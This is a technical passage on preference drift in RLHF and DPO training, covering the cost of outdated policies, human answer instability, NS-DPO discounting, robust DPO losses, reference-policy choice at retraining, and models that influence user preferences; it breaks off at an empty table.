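The old optimum falls short on the KL-regularized objective by 1.205, over four times the shortfall of the policy trained on mixed labels and ten times that of the reference policy, which has had no preference training. Lost reward accounts for 0.713 of this shortfall. The other 0.492 is the extra KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy in what is now the wrong direction.

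If preferences had changed the other way, from a gap of −1 to 4, the old optimum would fall 2.36 short of the new one. It would give B 73.1% of the time to users who strongly prefer A.

### When the change is small

Let Δ again be the change in reward. The new optimum is the old one multiplied by exp(Δ/β) and renormalized, so the cost is

β log E[exp(Δ/β)] − E[Δ],

where both averages are over responses from π_old. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, derives a general form of this equation for a different purpose, which is to train a model on responses written by an earlier version of it.

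To approximate the cost of a small change, split Δ into its average m and the deviation d from that average. The average cancels. For small d, exp(d/β) is about 1 + d/β + d²/(2β²), the middle term averages to zero, and log(1 + u) is about u. This leaves

cost ≈ Var(Δ) / (2β),

the variance of the reward change under the old policy, divided by 2β. Halving a small change therefore cuts its cost to about a quarter. The next table starts from the old gap of 4 and β = 1.

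| Gap at deployment | Exact cost | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.0026 | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 0.0088 |
| 0 | 0.603 | 0.141 |
| −1 | 1.205 | 0.221 |

The approximation is far too low for the reversal because the old policy gives B only 1.8% of the time, so the variance under that policy stays small even when most users want B.

When β is small, a developer can get the wrong answer even from the exact formula if they estimate it from samples. At β = 0.1, the old optimum almost always gives A. If the developer samples responses from it and scores them with an old and a new reward model, every sample shows the same change, so the estimated cost is zero, although the true cost is 1.0.

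Comparing two policies avoids this problem. If the developer has also trained a model on current labels, with the same reference policy and β, they can sample responses from the old model and average β log(π_old/π_new). In the example at β = 0.1, every sampled A contributes 1.0, because the new model almost never gives A. The estimate's accuracy depends on the new model, so the developer still needs enough current labels to learn r_T.

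### People who change their answers

The largest study that repeatedly gave the same people the same choices was about kidney transplants rather than chatbots. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The analysis covers 404 people who gave valid answers in three to five sessions, usually about two days apart.

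Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order so that people would not recognize the repeats. The team varied the difficulty of these six. In the easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest the features split four against four.

On average, people gave an answer different from their usual one 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the comparison was harder. Keswani and colleagues call this response instability.

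They also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then measured how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random comparisons, after correcting for chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

To see how this affects training, the team divided people at the median of each stability measure. A Bradley–Terry neural network's prediction error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on everyone's choices together. When the team trained the network on one session and tested it on later ones, its error rate for the unstable group rose with the number of choices since training. The rise was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions.

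Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had tested the method on a smaller scale, with 30 people in one study and 82 in another, and up to ten sessions over two weeks. People changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on controversial choices, and 1% of the time or less on uncontroversial ones in the second study. Accidental clicks probably explain little of this, because the second study asked people to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it in under 2% of trials.

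### How much disagreement a fixed reward produces

A fixed reward could also produce these figures, so they alone do not prove that anyone's preferences drifted. Suppose the Bradley–Terry probability describes one person's repeated answers to one question. If the reward gap between A and the alternative stays at 2.2, that person picks A with probability 0.9, and about 10% of their answers will differ from their usual one, both this week and next year. Fixed gaps between 1.4 and 2.8 produce the whole range from 20% down to 6%. A fixed reward also explains why harder questions get less stable answers, since they have smaller gaps.

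Researchers also count instability in different ways. A person who gives their usual answer with probability 0.9 departs from it 10% of the time, but gives different answers on two occasions 18% of the time, because either answer can be the unusual one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a rare repeat test on responses from language models. Ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. A fixed reward would also give 68% if people picked their usual answer with probability 0.8 each time. The true probability may be a little higher, since people could also answer "about the same" the second time, which did not count as agreement.

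The higher prediction error in the kidney study is also weak evidence of drift, because a person who answers more randomly is harder to predict at any time. The falling agreement between sessions and the rising error after training are better evidence, since constant noise produces neither. However, participants may have become tired. Those whose answers were stable relied on fewer features in later sessions, which Keswani and colleagues say could reflect either mental fatigue or a more settled view. They argue that training should follow changes caused by a more settled view but perhaps not those caused by fatigue, and that choices alone cannot distinguish the two.

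### Tests that separate drift from noise

Repeated comparisons give the most direct test, as long as people repeat them both within and between periods. Suppose someone prefers A with probability p₁ in the first period and p₂ in the second, and answers independently each time. Two answers from the same period disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two answers from different periods disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting the average of the two within-period rates from the between-period rate gives

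excess disagreement = (p₁ − p₂)².

If only noise causes disagreement, the rate between periods equals the average rate within them. In the running example, disagreement is 3.5% within the old period, 39.3% within the new one and 72.3% between them, which exceeds the within-period average by about 51 points. Averaging this excess over many people also makes it possible to detect changes in opposite directions, which cancel out in the overall share for A.

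The test is less useful for small changes because a shift from 90% to 80% produces an excess of only one percentage point. If everyone moves in the same direction, comparing the overall shares works better, and 200 independent labels from each period are enough to detect that shift. People may also remember their earlier answer within a session and so agree with themselves too often, which looks like drift between sessions.

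Most datasets contain few repeats, so a developer may instead fit separate reward models to labels from different periods. These models will differ even without drift, because each learns from a limited sample. The developer needs a baseline, such as the difference between models fitted to random halves of the same period's labels. A difference between periods suggests drift only if it exceeds this baseline. Prompts, responses and instructions should also match across periods as far as possible.

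Careless labelling shrinks all reward gaps towards zero, so it is a poor explanation for the differences if some gaps grow or reverse while others stay the same.

The simplest check is to test an old model on the latest labels. In the example, a model fitted to old labels has an average loss of 0.09 on other old labels and 2.94 on new ones. A model fitted to new labels still has a loss of 0.58 on them because the new preference is weaker, so the outdated reward accounts for the remaining 2.36. A developer should therefore always compare the old model with a newly fitted one. If both do equally badly on recent labels, those labels are probably noisy.

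This excess loss of 2.36 differs from the policy's cost of 1.205 because the loss averages over the choices people make now, while the cost averages over the old policy's responses. The two therefore use the KL divergence in opposite directions.

### Evidence from language models

There is very little direct evidence on drift in the preference data used to train language models. No published study appears to have asked the same labellers to compare the same responses again after several months. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that most modelling techniques for language models do not allow for changing preferences.

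The closest large study, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed the same. Visitors to this public website compare answers from two anonymous models and can choose either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Comparing each voter only with themselves gave an increase of 1.90 points, so a change in who was voting cannot explain all of it. Voters who joined later were also harsher on their first vote. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of prompts barely changed the result, although the data did not include the prompts themselves.

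However, this change mostly doesn't matter for DPO and RLHF, because the gaps between responses seem to have stayed the same. During 2024, voters who chose one of the two answers picked the stronger model's answer as often at the end as at the start (the estimated trend was 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). The rise in "both are bad" votes matters more to a developer who trains on separate "good" and "bad" labels, because an answer labeled "good" in 2023 might be labeled "bad" in 2024.

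The stable share does not rule out drift in the gaps. It is an average over many prompts and pairs of models, so opposite changes could cancel out. Voters could also have come to prefer shorter answers without changing how often the stronger model won. The share did fall during 2023, but there were few votes then, and they covered a small set of models.

Chen and colleagues also show how a developer could measure shared drift. For each model, they estimated monthly changes in votes from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted those changes from the votes on pairs that did. This cut the average trend in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could similarly measure drift by having people relabel a fixed set of response pairs in every round of data collection.

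Other studies follow users over time but do not collect the comparisons that RLHF needs. In a two-week trial, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had eight people rate 71 chatbot conversations straight afterward and again about 44 hours later. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases, falling in 32 of them. Some participants had checked the advice or tried it out in the meantime, so a label given straight after a conversation may not reflect what they later learned. But trust was the only one of the five qualities rated that changed by a statistically significant amount, and the result was only just significant (p = 0.045).

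*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks about everyday preferences, such as food and working habits. Before a planned new experience, each person rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences that took place, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

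That figure probably includes some noise. Ratings linked to cancelled plans could have served as a baseline, but the main estimate excludes them. About 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they resemble the people who label preferences, though they did not label responses in this study.

### What preference datasets leave out

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing for lasting changes that stressful work might cause in labellers' state of mind. Preference datasets usually omit what labellers had seen earlier, how long they had been working, their breaks, their workload and their other tasks. Without these records, a developer who notices that labels changed in March may be unable to tell whether the cause was new opinions, a new contractor or a month of distressing material.

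Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how much such a change could matter. If 20% of labels come from people in an altered state, and that state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain response, the share of all labels favoring that response rises by 3 points. For two equally liked responses, the share rises from 50% to 53%, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0 to 0.12.

With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would then give the favoured response 77% of the time. But if users still like both responses equally, the cost formula gives a loss of only 0.015, so a clearly visible change in a model's behaviour can mean little loss for users.

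Shared working conditions also make drift harder to measure. If 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they give about as much information as 48 independent labellers. The 0.1 is assumed, since nobody has measured this correlation for preference labelling. The Arena votes have a similar problem. When Chen and colleagues allowed for events that affect all votes in the same week, the standard error of their main estimate rose from 0.07 to 0.18. Analysts who treat every label as independent can mistake one unusual week for a trend.

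In the audit, developers who have the records check whether labels change with time on task and calendar date, especially on distressing topics. They also check whether many labellers change at once, for example after new instructions. If the changes disappear after controlling for topic, model version and instructions, the labellers' state of mind becomes a less likely explanation.

For outsiders, who can examine only the finished models, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest a test of 200 prompts, half about trauma or loneliness and the rest split between neutral questions and borderline safety cases. They predict that affected models will offer immediate, unconditional validation on the distressing prompts but not on the neutral ones.

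They plan a first trial on three versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B, taken before DPO, after DPO, and after later training on checked answers. The trial would test whether the measurements are reliable, but it could not show that the labellers' state caused any difference, which would require the labellers' own records or a controlled experiment on labelling conditions.

An ordinary held-out test set would not reveal the problem either. If its labels come from the same people under the same conditions, a reward model that has learned their altered preferences will appear accurate.

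## Correcting for drift in the loss and at retraining

A developer whose labels carry dates can correct for drift during training, most directly by giving old labels less weight in the loss. If the weight falls too slowly with age, the trained model still reflects the old preference, but if it falls too quickly, too few labels have much effect on training.

### Non-stationary DPO

Son and colleagues presented non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Its target is the closed-form optimum for the deployment reward, r_T. (Whether newer preferences are better ones is a question for the next section.)

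But no label comes from time T. The labels cover periods 1 to T − 1, and the developer has to estimate r_T from them. NS-DPO gives a label from period t the weight γ^(T−t−1), where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Labels from the last period have weight 1, those from the period before have weight γ, and so on. The loss is

L(θ) = −Σ γ^(T−t−1) log σ(β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]),

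where the sum runs over all labels. As γ approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary DPO loss.

NS-DPO gives older labels less weight, but it still fits one policy to labels that came from different rewards, so it doesn't fix the step of the derivation that fails under drift. At γ = 0.95, a label's weight halves every 13.5 periods, so a label that is 50 periods old has 8% of the weight of a new one. In the gradient, this factor multiplies the weight that DPO already gives each label, so the labels with the most influence are recent ones that contradict the current policy. The method needs a timestamp for each label and almost no extra computation.

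### The regret bound and its recommended γ

Son and colleagues also prove a guarantee for NS-DPO. They consider log-linear policies, which have d parameters and give each response a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. Let θ*_t be the parameters of the best policy for r_t. The drift budget B_T is an upper limit on the total distance that these parameters travel:

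Σ_t ‖θ*_{t+1} − θ*_t‖ ≤ B_T.

The guarantee concerns regret, which is the average deployment reward of the best policy for r_T minus that of the trained policy. Unlike the cost of an outdated policy, regret leaves out the KL penalty. In the May 2025 version of the paper, the recommended discount is

γ = 1 − √(B_T / (dT)).

With this γ and n labels, the regret is, with high probability, at most on the order of d √B_T n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof also requires that every period have a similar number of labels and that the reference policy sample responses with sufficiently varied features.

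The bound contains two errors. If labels are spread evenly over time, the error from having too few effective labels is proportional to √(1 − γ), and the error from outdated labels is proportional to B_T / (T(1 − γ)). Moving γ closer to 1 reduces the first error and increases the second.

For a fixed drift budget B_T, halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels. Son and colleagues compare this with standard methods for an unchanging reward, whose bounds shrink as n^(−1/2) and so halve with four times as many labels. If preferences drift at a steady rate, B_T grows in proportion to the number of periods, so collecting labels over more periods doesn't lower the bound.

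The formula is hard to apply to a language model because the developer knows neither B_T nor a suitable d. Its result also depends on how the parameters are defined. If the running example has one parameter for each response, the best parameters move from (2, −2) to (−0.5, 0.5), a distance of 3.5. With 100 periods of labels, T is 101, d is 2, and the formula gives γ = 0.87. Doubling the scale of the features would halve this distance and raise γ to 0.91 without changing the policies. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how γ should fall as drift increases than for setting its value.

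### Choosing γ in the running example

Suppose a developer has the same number of labels from each of 100 periods, and the preference reversed after period 80. The labels from the last 20 periods then have a share of (1 − γ^20) / (1 − γ^100) of the total weight. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the policy gives A with probability equal to the weighted share of labels that favour A.

| γ | Weight on new labels | A under NS-DPO | Cost under r_T | Effective periods | Standard error of A's share |
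|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 20% | 83.9% | 0.712 | 100 | 0.7 points |
| 0.99 | 29% | 77.7% | 0.560 | 92 | 1.0 points |
| 0.95 | 65% | 52.2% | 0.143 | 39 | 2.1 points |
| 0.9 | 88% | 35.6% | 0.018 | 19 | 3.2 points |
| 0.8 | 99% | 27.7% | 0.0002 | 9 | 4.7 points |

The optimum for current users gives A 26.9% of the time. The number of effective periods measures how much data remains after discounting, and equals the squared total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. The standard errors are for 10 labels on this pair in each period.

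The values in the cost column are for unlimited labels. With 10 labels per period, sampling error raises the cost slightly, and γ = 0.8 is still the best of the five values, at an expected cost of about 0.006. With one label per period, γ = 0.9 is better, at about 0.04 compared with 0.055 for γ = 0.8. The best γ therefore depends on the number of labels as well as the date of the change.

A small β makes a wrong γ more harmful. Son and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their three language-model experiments and γ = 0.95 in two of them. In the running example, these values produce a policy that gives A 71% of the time. The new labels have most of the weight, but the old preference was so much stronger that the weighted labels still slightly favour A, and the small β exaggerates that slight preference. With γ = 0.9, the policy would give A only 0.3% of the time.

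The discount also applies to prompts on which opinion has not changed. At γ = 0.9, it makes estimates for those prompts about 2.3 times as noisy, with no benefit.

A simpler alternative is a sliding window, which weights the labels from the last w periods equally and drops the rest. In the example, a window of 20 periods gives 26.9% with a standard error of 3.1 points, so it is about as noisy as γ = 0.9 but has no bias. The window is the better choice if the developer knows when the change happened, for example because a new contractor took over. But a window of 33 periods includes 13 from before the change and gives A 55% of the time, and a window of 10 raises the standard error to 4.4 points.

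### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first compared these methods on artificial data with a known reward. The data covered 100 periods with 20 comparisons each. The reward stayed constant for 33 periods, changed gradually over the next 33, and then stayed constant. They measured reward accuracy, the share of test pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the same order as current preferences.

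Ordinary DPO did worst. NS-DPO stayed above 80% accuracy for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97, and at higher values it began to behave like DPO. The best sliding window, 33 periods long, reached a similar accuracy but needed more training steps. A 10-period window trained even more slowly, and windows long enough to include conflicting preferences did worse. This supports discounting when the date of a change is unknown, although many values of γ worked because the reward stayed constant for the last third of the data.

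Three further experiments used Llama 2 7B, a chat model from 2023.

| Data | Simulated change | γ | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion surveys on global issues | Gradual, from US answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | 0.95 | NS-DPO above 60%, DPO and IPO about 55% |
| UltraFeedback | Sudden, from one reward model's labels to another's | 0.95 | NS-DPO always above 50%, well ahead of DPO after late, large changes |
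| Helpful–harmless | Sudden or gradual, from a helpfulness score to a safety score | Depends on the date of the change | NS-DPO over 10 points ahead of DPO after gradual change |

In the two tests with sudden changes, Son and colleagues varied the date of the change and the share of pairs whose label reversed. NS-DPO led by up to 20 points when most labels reversed shortly before the end. In the UltraFeedback test, it did about as well as DPO when at most 70% of labels reversed, including when none did. A developer who is unsure whether preferences have drifted may therefore lose little by using a mild discount, at least with thousands of labels.

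For the sudden changes in the helpful–harmless data, they set γ to 1 − log(100)/k, where k is the number of periods since the change. This limits the weight of every outdated label to about 1% of a new one's. It gives γ = 0.77 in the running example, but a developer can use it only if they know the date of the change. (The paper's printed formula for the gradual change has the weights of the two scores the wrong way round, so anyone repeating the test should check the published code.)

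Son and colleagues also tried adding the period number to each prompt and training with ordinary DPO. In principle, this lets the model learn a separate preference for each period. In the survey test, however, it did about as well as DPO without period numbers, possibly because the test period, 101, never occurred in training and the model had to learn from the text alone that 101 resembles 100 more than it resembles 5.

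All the drift in these experiments is simulated, and in each one preferences stopped changing well before the last label. The prompt distribution and the reference policy stayed fixed. The tests also used pairs of existing responses, so they don't show whether users would prefer the trained model's own responses.

Old preferences can also affect the trained policy through the reference policy. Son and colleagues made their reference policy by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses in the dataset, without discounting the old ones. If a developer did this in the running example, the reference policy would give A 84% of the time instead of 50%. With γ = 0.95 and β = 0.1, the trained policy would give A 93% of the time instead of 71%. The developer could not detect this from reward accuracy, because the implicit reward divides out the reference policy. The developer should therefore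 discount or remove old responses in fine-tuning too.

### Losses that guard against a range of preferences

If all the labels are old, neither discounting nor a window can help, because the data favours A 98.2% of the time however it is weighted. A robust loss, as in Mandal and colleagues' method, trains for the worst case and requires no new labels.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such losses. Both allow the prompts, responses and labels to change together. KLDPO covers all distributions within a certain KL divergence of the data. In practice, it weights each example by the exponential of its loss divided by a temperature, so badly predicted examples count more. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples would have to move to turn one distribution into another. WDPO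 adds a penalty when small changes to an example would change its loss a lot.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that it is too cautious to guard against unlikely prompts and responses. Their method, DPO-PRO, covers changes only in the probability that people prefer one response. If q is the estimated probability, the worst case can be any p with

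(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q),

where ρ sets the amount of caution. The method needs an estimate of q for each pair, for example from several labellers. With a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, the right side is zero, and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. It is therefore no help with the most common kind of preference data unless the developer first softens the labels.

*TPO*, a method from Jian and Yang (October 2026), sets separate limits on changes in the mix of user groups, the prompts within each group, and the labels. In the worst case, up to a share ρ of the labels are reversed. When the response labeled as preferred has the higher implicit reward, this adds ρ times the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards to the loss. Even if all labels for a pair agree, the loss is therefore lowest at a finite gap of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or 2.9 at ρ = 0.05.

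The running example shows what this caution costs. The policies below have seen only old labels, and β = 1.

| Loss | A | Shortfall if preferences stay the same | Shortfall after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 98.2% | 0 | 1.205 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 94.0% | 0.031 | 1.026 |
| TPO, label part only, ρ = 0.05 | 93.3% | 0.040 | 1.000 |
| KLDPO, temperature 1 | 88.1% | 0.130 | 0.829 |
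| No preference training | 50% | 1.325 | 0.120 |

Making these losses more cautious moves the policy closer to the reference policy, but none of them makes it favour B. They give a label for B extra weight only while the policy favours A, so the extra weight disappears once the policy is indifferent. Robust training can therefore weaken an old preference but cannot detect that it has reversed. Dropping preference training altogether would be better than ordinary DPO only if the chance of a reversal were above about 55%.

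DPO-PRO protects least against reversals of strong preferences, because the range of probabilities it covers narrows as q(1 − q) shrinks, and q(1 − q) is small when people nearly agree. At ρ = 0.1, the largest value Kim and colleagues tested, the range around an even split is 34% to 66%, but for the old preference of 98.2% it extends down only to 94%. To include the new preference of 26.9%, ρ would have to be about 29.

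### Results for the robust losses

Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then tested it as the preference shifted towards anger. DPO did best when the test preference was close to the training preference, but it became much worse as the preference shifted, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable. Xu and colleagues also prove that the estimation errors of WDPO and KLDPO shrink at least as fast as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO. The slower rate may reflect the proof technique, since they leave open whether a faster rate is possible.

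Their other results include large gains on general benchmarks, though none of these measures changed preferences. With Llama 3.1 8B, KLDPO raised the instruction-following score from 62% under DPO to as much as 75%, and the math score from 3% to as much as 24%. But Jian and Yang's ordinary DPO reached 75.4% and 19.5% on the same two benchmarks with the same base model. The training data and settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but much of KLDPO's gain may come from a weak DPO baseline. On one reasoning benchmark, KLDPO lowered the score from 44% to between 34% and 36%.

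Kim and colleagues randomly reversed preferences in UltraFeedback and trained Phi-3-mini on the altered data. A noise level of α changes a true preference probability q to q(1 − α) + (1 − q)α. At α = 0.6 the labels favour the wrong response, which resembles a reversal of preferences. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the model's response to the dataset's preferred one.

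| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO gained at most 2 points at the highest noise level, and every method remained far below its result on clean labels. DPO-PRO's disadvantage on clean labels was larger in a second task, in which a model wrote reward functions for a maternal health programme in India. Without noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%, but at α = 0.3 DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%.

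Jian and Yang tested TPO on preferences between texts expressing different emotions. They changed the preference by blending two reward functions in new proportions. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5 0.5B.

| Method | No change | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9% | 82.9% |
| WDPO | 84.9% | 84.0% |
| TPO, label part only | 85.6% | 83.3% |
| TPO, prompt part only | 85.9% | 85.0% |
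| TPO, all parts | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Full TPO loses no accuracy when nothing changes. But when preferences changed, the part that guards against changed labels helped by only 0.4 points, while the part that guards against changed prompts helped by 2.1. The benefit may therefore come mostly from general regularization. A robust loss also doesn't always help, even when preferences change. On Llama 3.2 1B, WDPO did worse than DPO both without a change (87.5% vs. 88.8%) and with changed preferences (85.3% vs. 86.9%).

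If a developer can collect some current labels, these results favour collecting them and giving the old ones less weight. Robust losses are better suited to protecting against small changes when new labels are unavailable.

### The reference policy at retraining

A developer who retrains regularly also has to choose the reference policy for each round. Suppose round k has reward r_k and ends at its optimum. As an earlier section showed, using the latest policy as the next reference carries old preferences forward. After k rounds, this gives

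π_k ∝ π_0 exp((r_1 + r_2 + … + r_k)/β),

where π_0 is the original reference policy. All past rewards add up with equal weight, however old they are. If the developer keeps the original reference policy, only the newest reward counts.

Between these two choices lies a geometric mixture, a reference policy proportional to π_0^(1−α) π_{k−1}^α. It gives

π_k ∝ π_0 exp((r_k + α r_{k−1} + α² r_{k−2} + …)/β).

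Old rewards fade exponentially when α is below 1. This is like the discount in NS-DPO but applies to rewards instead of labels, so a strong old preference keeps its full strength in the sum. At α = 0.5, the log-odds of A in the running example after one round of training on new labels are 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, so the policy gives A 73.1% of the time.

The table shows the example over several rounds. The policy starts at the old optimum, and every round uses fresh labels that reflect the new gap of −1.

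| Rounds on new labels | Latest policy as reference | Original reference | Equal mixture | Equal mixture, β doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 81.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 26.9% | 37.8% | 56.2% |
| 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 14.0% | 30.1% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 26.9% | 12.0% | 27.0% |

The equal mixture overshoots because its weights, 1, ½, ¼ and so on, add up to 2. In the long run, this has the same effect as training with half the intended β. Dividing β by 1 − α, which here means doubling it, corrects this and turns the sum into a weighted average of past rewards. The policy then settles at the right value, but more slowly. Averaging past rewards can help when each round has few labels or when preferences fluctuate around a stable average. After a lasting change, the policy adapts faster if the original reference is kept.

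Some methods add up rewards on purpose. Zhang proposes training agents with a KL penalty measured against the earlier version of the model that generated the data, which removes the need for a separate reference model. With one fixed reward, k rounds of exact steps at penalty strength β give the same policy as one round at β/k, and the policy steadily approaches the highest reward.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give a second reason to return to the original model. They ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter model, collecting new comparisons in each round from a larger reward model that simulated the labellers. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust choice. When they continued from the latest policy, errors from earlier reward models persisted, and the average true reward did not rise above zero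 in the third and fourth rounds.

Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from an average of the previous round's initial and final weights. Performance improved steadily but did not catch up with restarting. In a log-linear policy, averaging weights gives a geometric mixture. But because the starting point moves forward each round, old rewards all remain in the sum at the same reduced strength instead of fading.

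In their experiment, it worked best to train each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds rather than only the newest. This result does not carry over to drifting preferences, because the simulated labellers' preferences never changed, so old labels were as accurate as new ones. A developer who sees signs of drift could keep all the data but give older comparisons less weight, and still restart from the original model.

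### Adjusting rewards at generation time

A developer can also apply current preferences when the model generates a response, without changing its weights. One way is to sample several candidates from the reference policy and choose among them with probability proportional to exp(r_T/β). As the number of candidates grows, the distribution of chosen responses approaches the closed-form optimum for r_T. In the running example, with four candidates, this method chooses A 32% of the time, close to the optimal 26.9%. When preferences change again, the developer only has to replace the reward model.

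The method works much less well with a policy that has already learned the old preference. Choosing by the change in reward would then be correct in theory, but 93% of the time four samples from the old optimum are all A, so there is nothing else to choose. Generating several candidates also multiplies the computation for every response.

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) shows that, for predictions of a yes-or-no outcome, a developer does at least as well by training without preferences and applying them afterwards, whatever the later objective is. The main condition is that building preferences into training makes extra information less valuable to the learner. Such training can blur distinctions that a later objective needs, and no later adjustment can recover them. Gans extends the argument to RLHF, where training for one fixed objective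 makes a model less adaptable to others.

The argument assumes that someone can apply the right decision rule afterwards without effort. Gans finds that building preferences in can be better when using the detailed predictions takes too much mental effort. Chatbot users are in a similar position, since few would want to compare several candidate answers to every question. A reward model can choose for them, but then it has to be up to date.

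Adding instructions to the prompt takes less compute than generating extra candidates. In EXACT, Yu and colleagues describe a user's preferences with words such as "concise" or "formal". For each new prompt, the system finds the most similar earlier one and adds the words that fitted the user's choice there. New feedback updates this memory without any training, and the extra steps take about 5% of the time needed to respond. But the memory does not account for when feedback was given. If a prompt occurs twice, the system keeps the description that best fits its own comparison, even if the other is newer. To follow drift, the system would have to favour recent entries.

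*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) introduces a selection method designed for changing preferences. A network with about 100,000 parameters chooses which of several language models' responses to show and learns from the user's rating. When a rating is surprisingly far from the prediction, the network becomes less certain about the features involved, but not about others, and tries other responses where those features apply. For example, a user who starts to want longer answers still wants accurate ones, but a sliding window or a uniform discount would also discard what the network had learned about accuracy.

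They tested the method on ratings from 1,500 users of 21 language models, with simulated changes in preference. With moderate drift, it scored 4 points higher than always choosing the response with the best predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than sliding windows and discounting. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always choosing the best predicted rating. Under drift, a network that stopped learning after its initial training scored 0.480, worse than random choice at 0.537.

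### Preferences after the last label

None of these methods predicts what people will want after the last label or rating. In NS-DPO, moving T from next month to next year multiplies every weight by the same factor, which leaves the best policy unchanged. A robust loss is designed for changes of a chosen size, but the old labels contain no information about what size to choose. PEARL can adapt during deployment, but only after a user has rated a response that no longer suits them.

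For a model with fixed weights and a fixed reward model, the remaining choice is how often to collect labels and retrain. Suppose a policy is optimal for the new gap of −1, and people's preference for B then grows by 0.1 a month. The policy falls short of the optimal objective value by 0.032 after six months and by 0.115 after twelve. For small changes, this shortfall grows roughly with the square of the change, so retraining twice as often cuts the shortfall just before each update to about a quarter.

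## When the deployed policy changes the preferences it is judged by

The preference changes discussed so far had causes unrelated to the model, but people who use a model every day may come to want what it gives them. In experiments that Tomašev and colleagues review, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy issues, and short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. If the policy affects the reward, the usual closed-form solution no longer gives the best policy, and it is harder to define "best".

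### The extra term in the optimum

An earlier section covered policies that change which prompts occur. Here the prompt stays the same, and the policy changes how much people like each response. Let r_π(y) be the reward of response y once people have adjusted to policy π. For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r_π(y) − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Making a response more likely now has an additional effect, because it can change the reward of every response. At a maximum, the following quantity must be the same for all of them:

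r_π(y) + Σ_y′ π(y′) ∂r_π(y′)/∂π(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The sum in the middle is new. Calling it I_π(y), for influence, and solving for the policy gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp([r_π(y) + I_π(y)]/β).

This resembles the closed-form optimum, but π appears on both sides, so we have to solve for it. The equation can have several solutions, some of which are not maxima, because the objective may no longer be concave.

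Suppose B's reward is always 0 and A's is −3 + 6p, where p is the probability that the deployed model gives A, so people like A more the more often they see it. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the influence term is 6p for A and 0 for B. The log-odds of A at a maximum are therefore 12p − 3, whereas a developer who ignores influence would set them to 6p − 3.

### Freezing, retraining or counting the influence

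A developer could train in three ways, which lead to very different policies. The last column gives J after people have adjusted.

| Procedure | A's share | Reward gap after adjustment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
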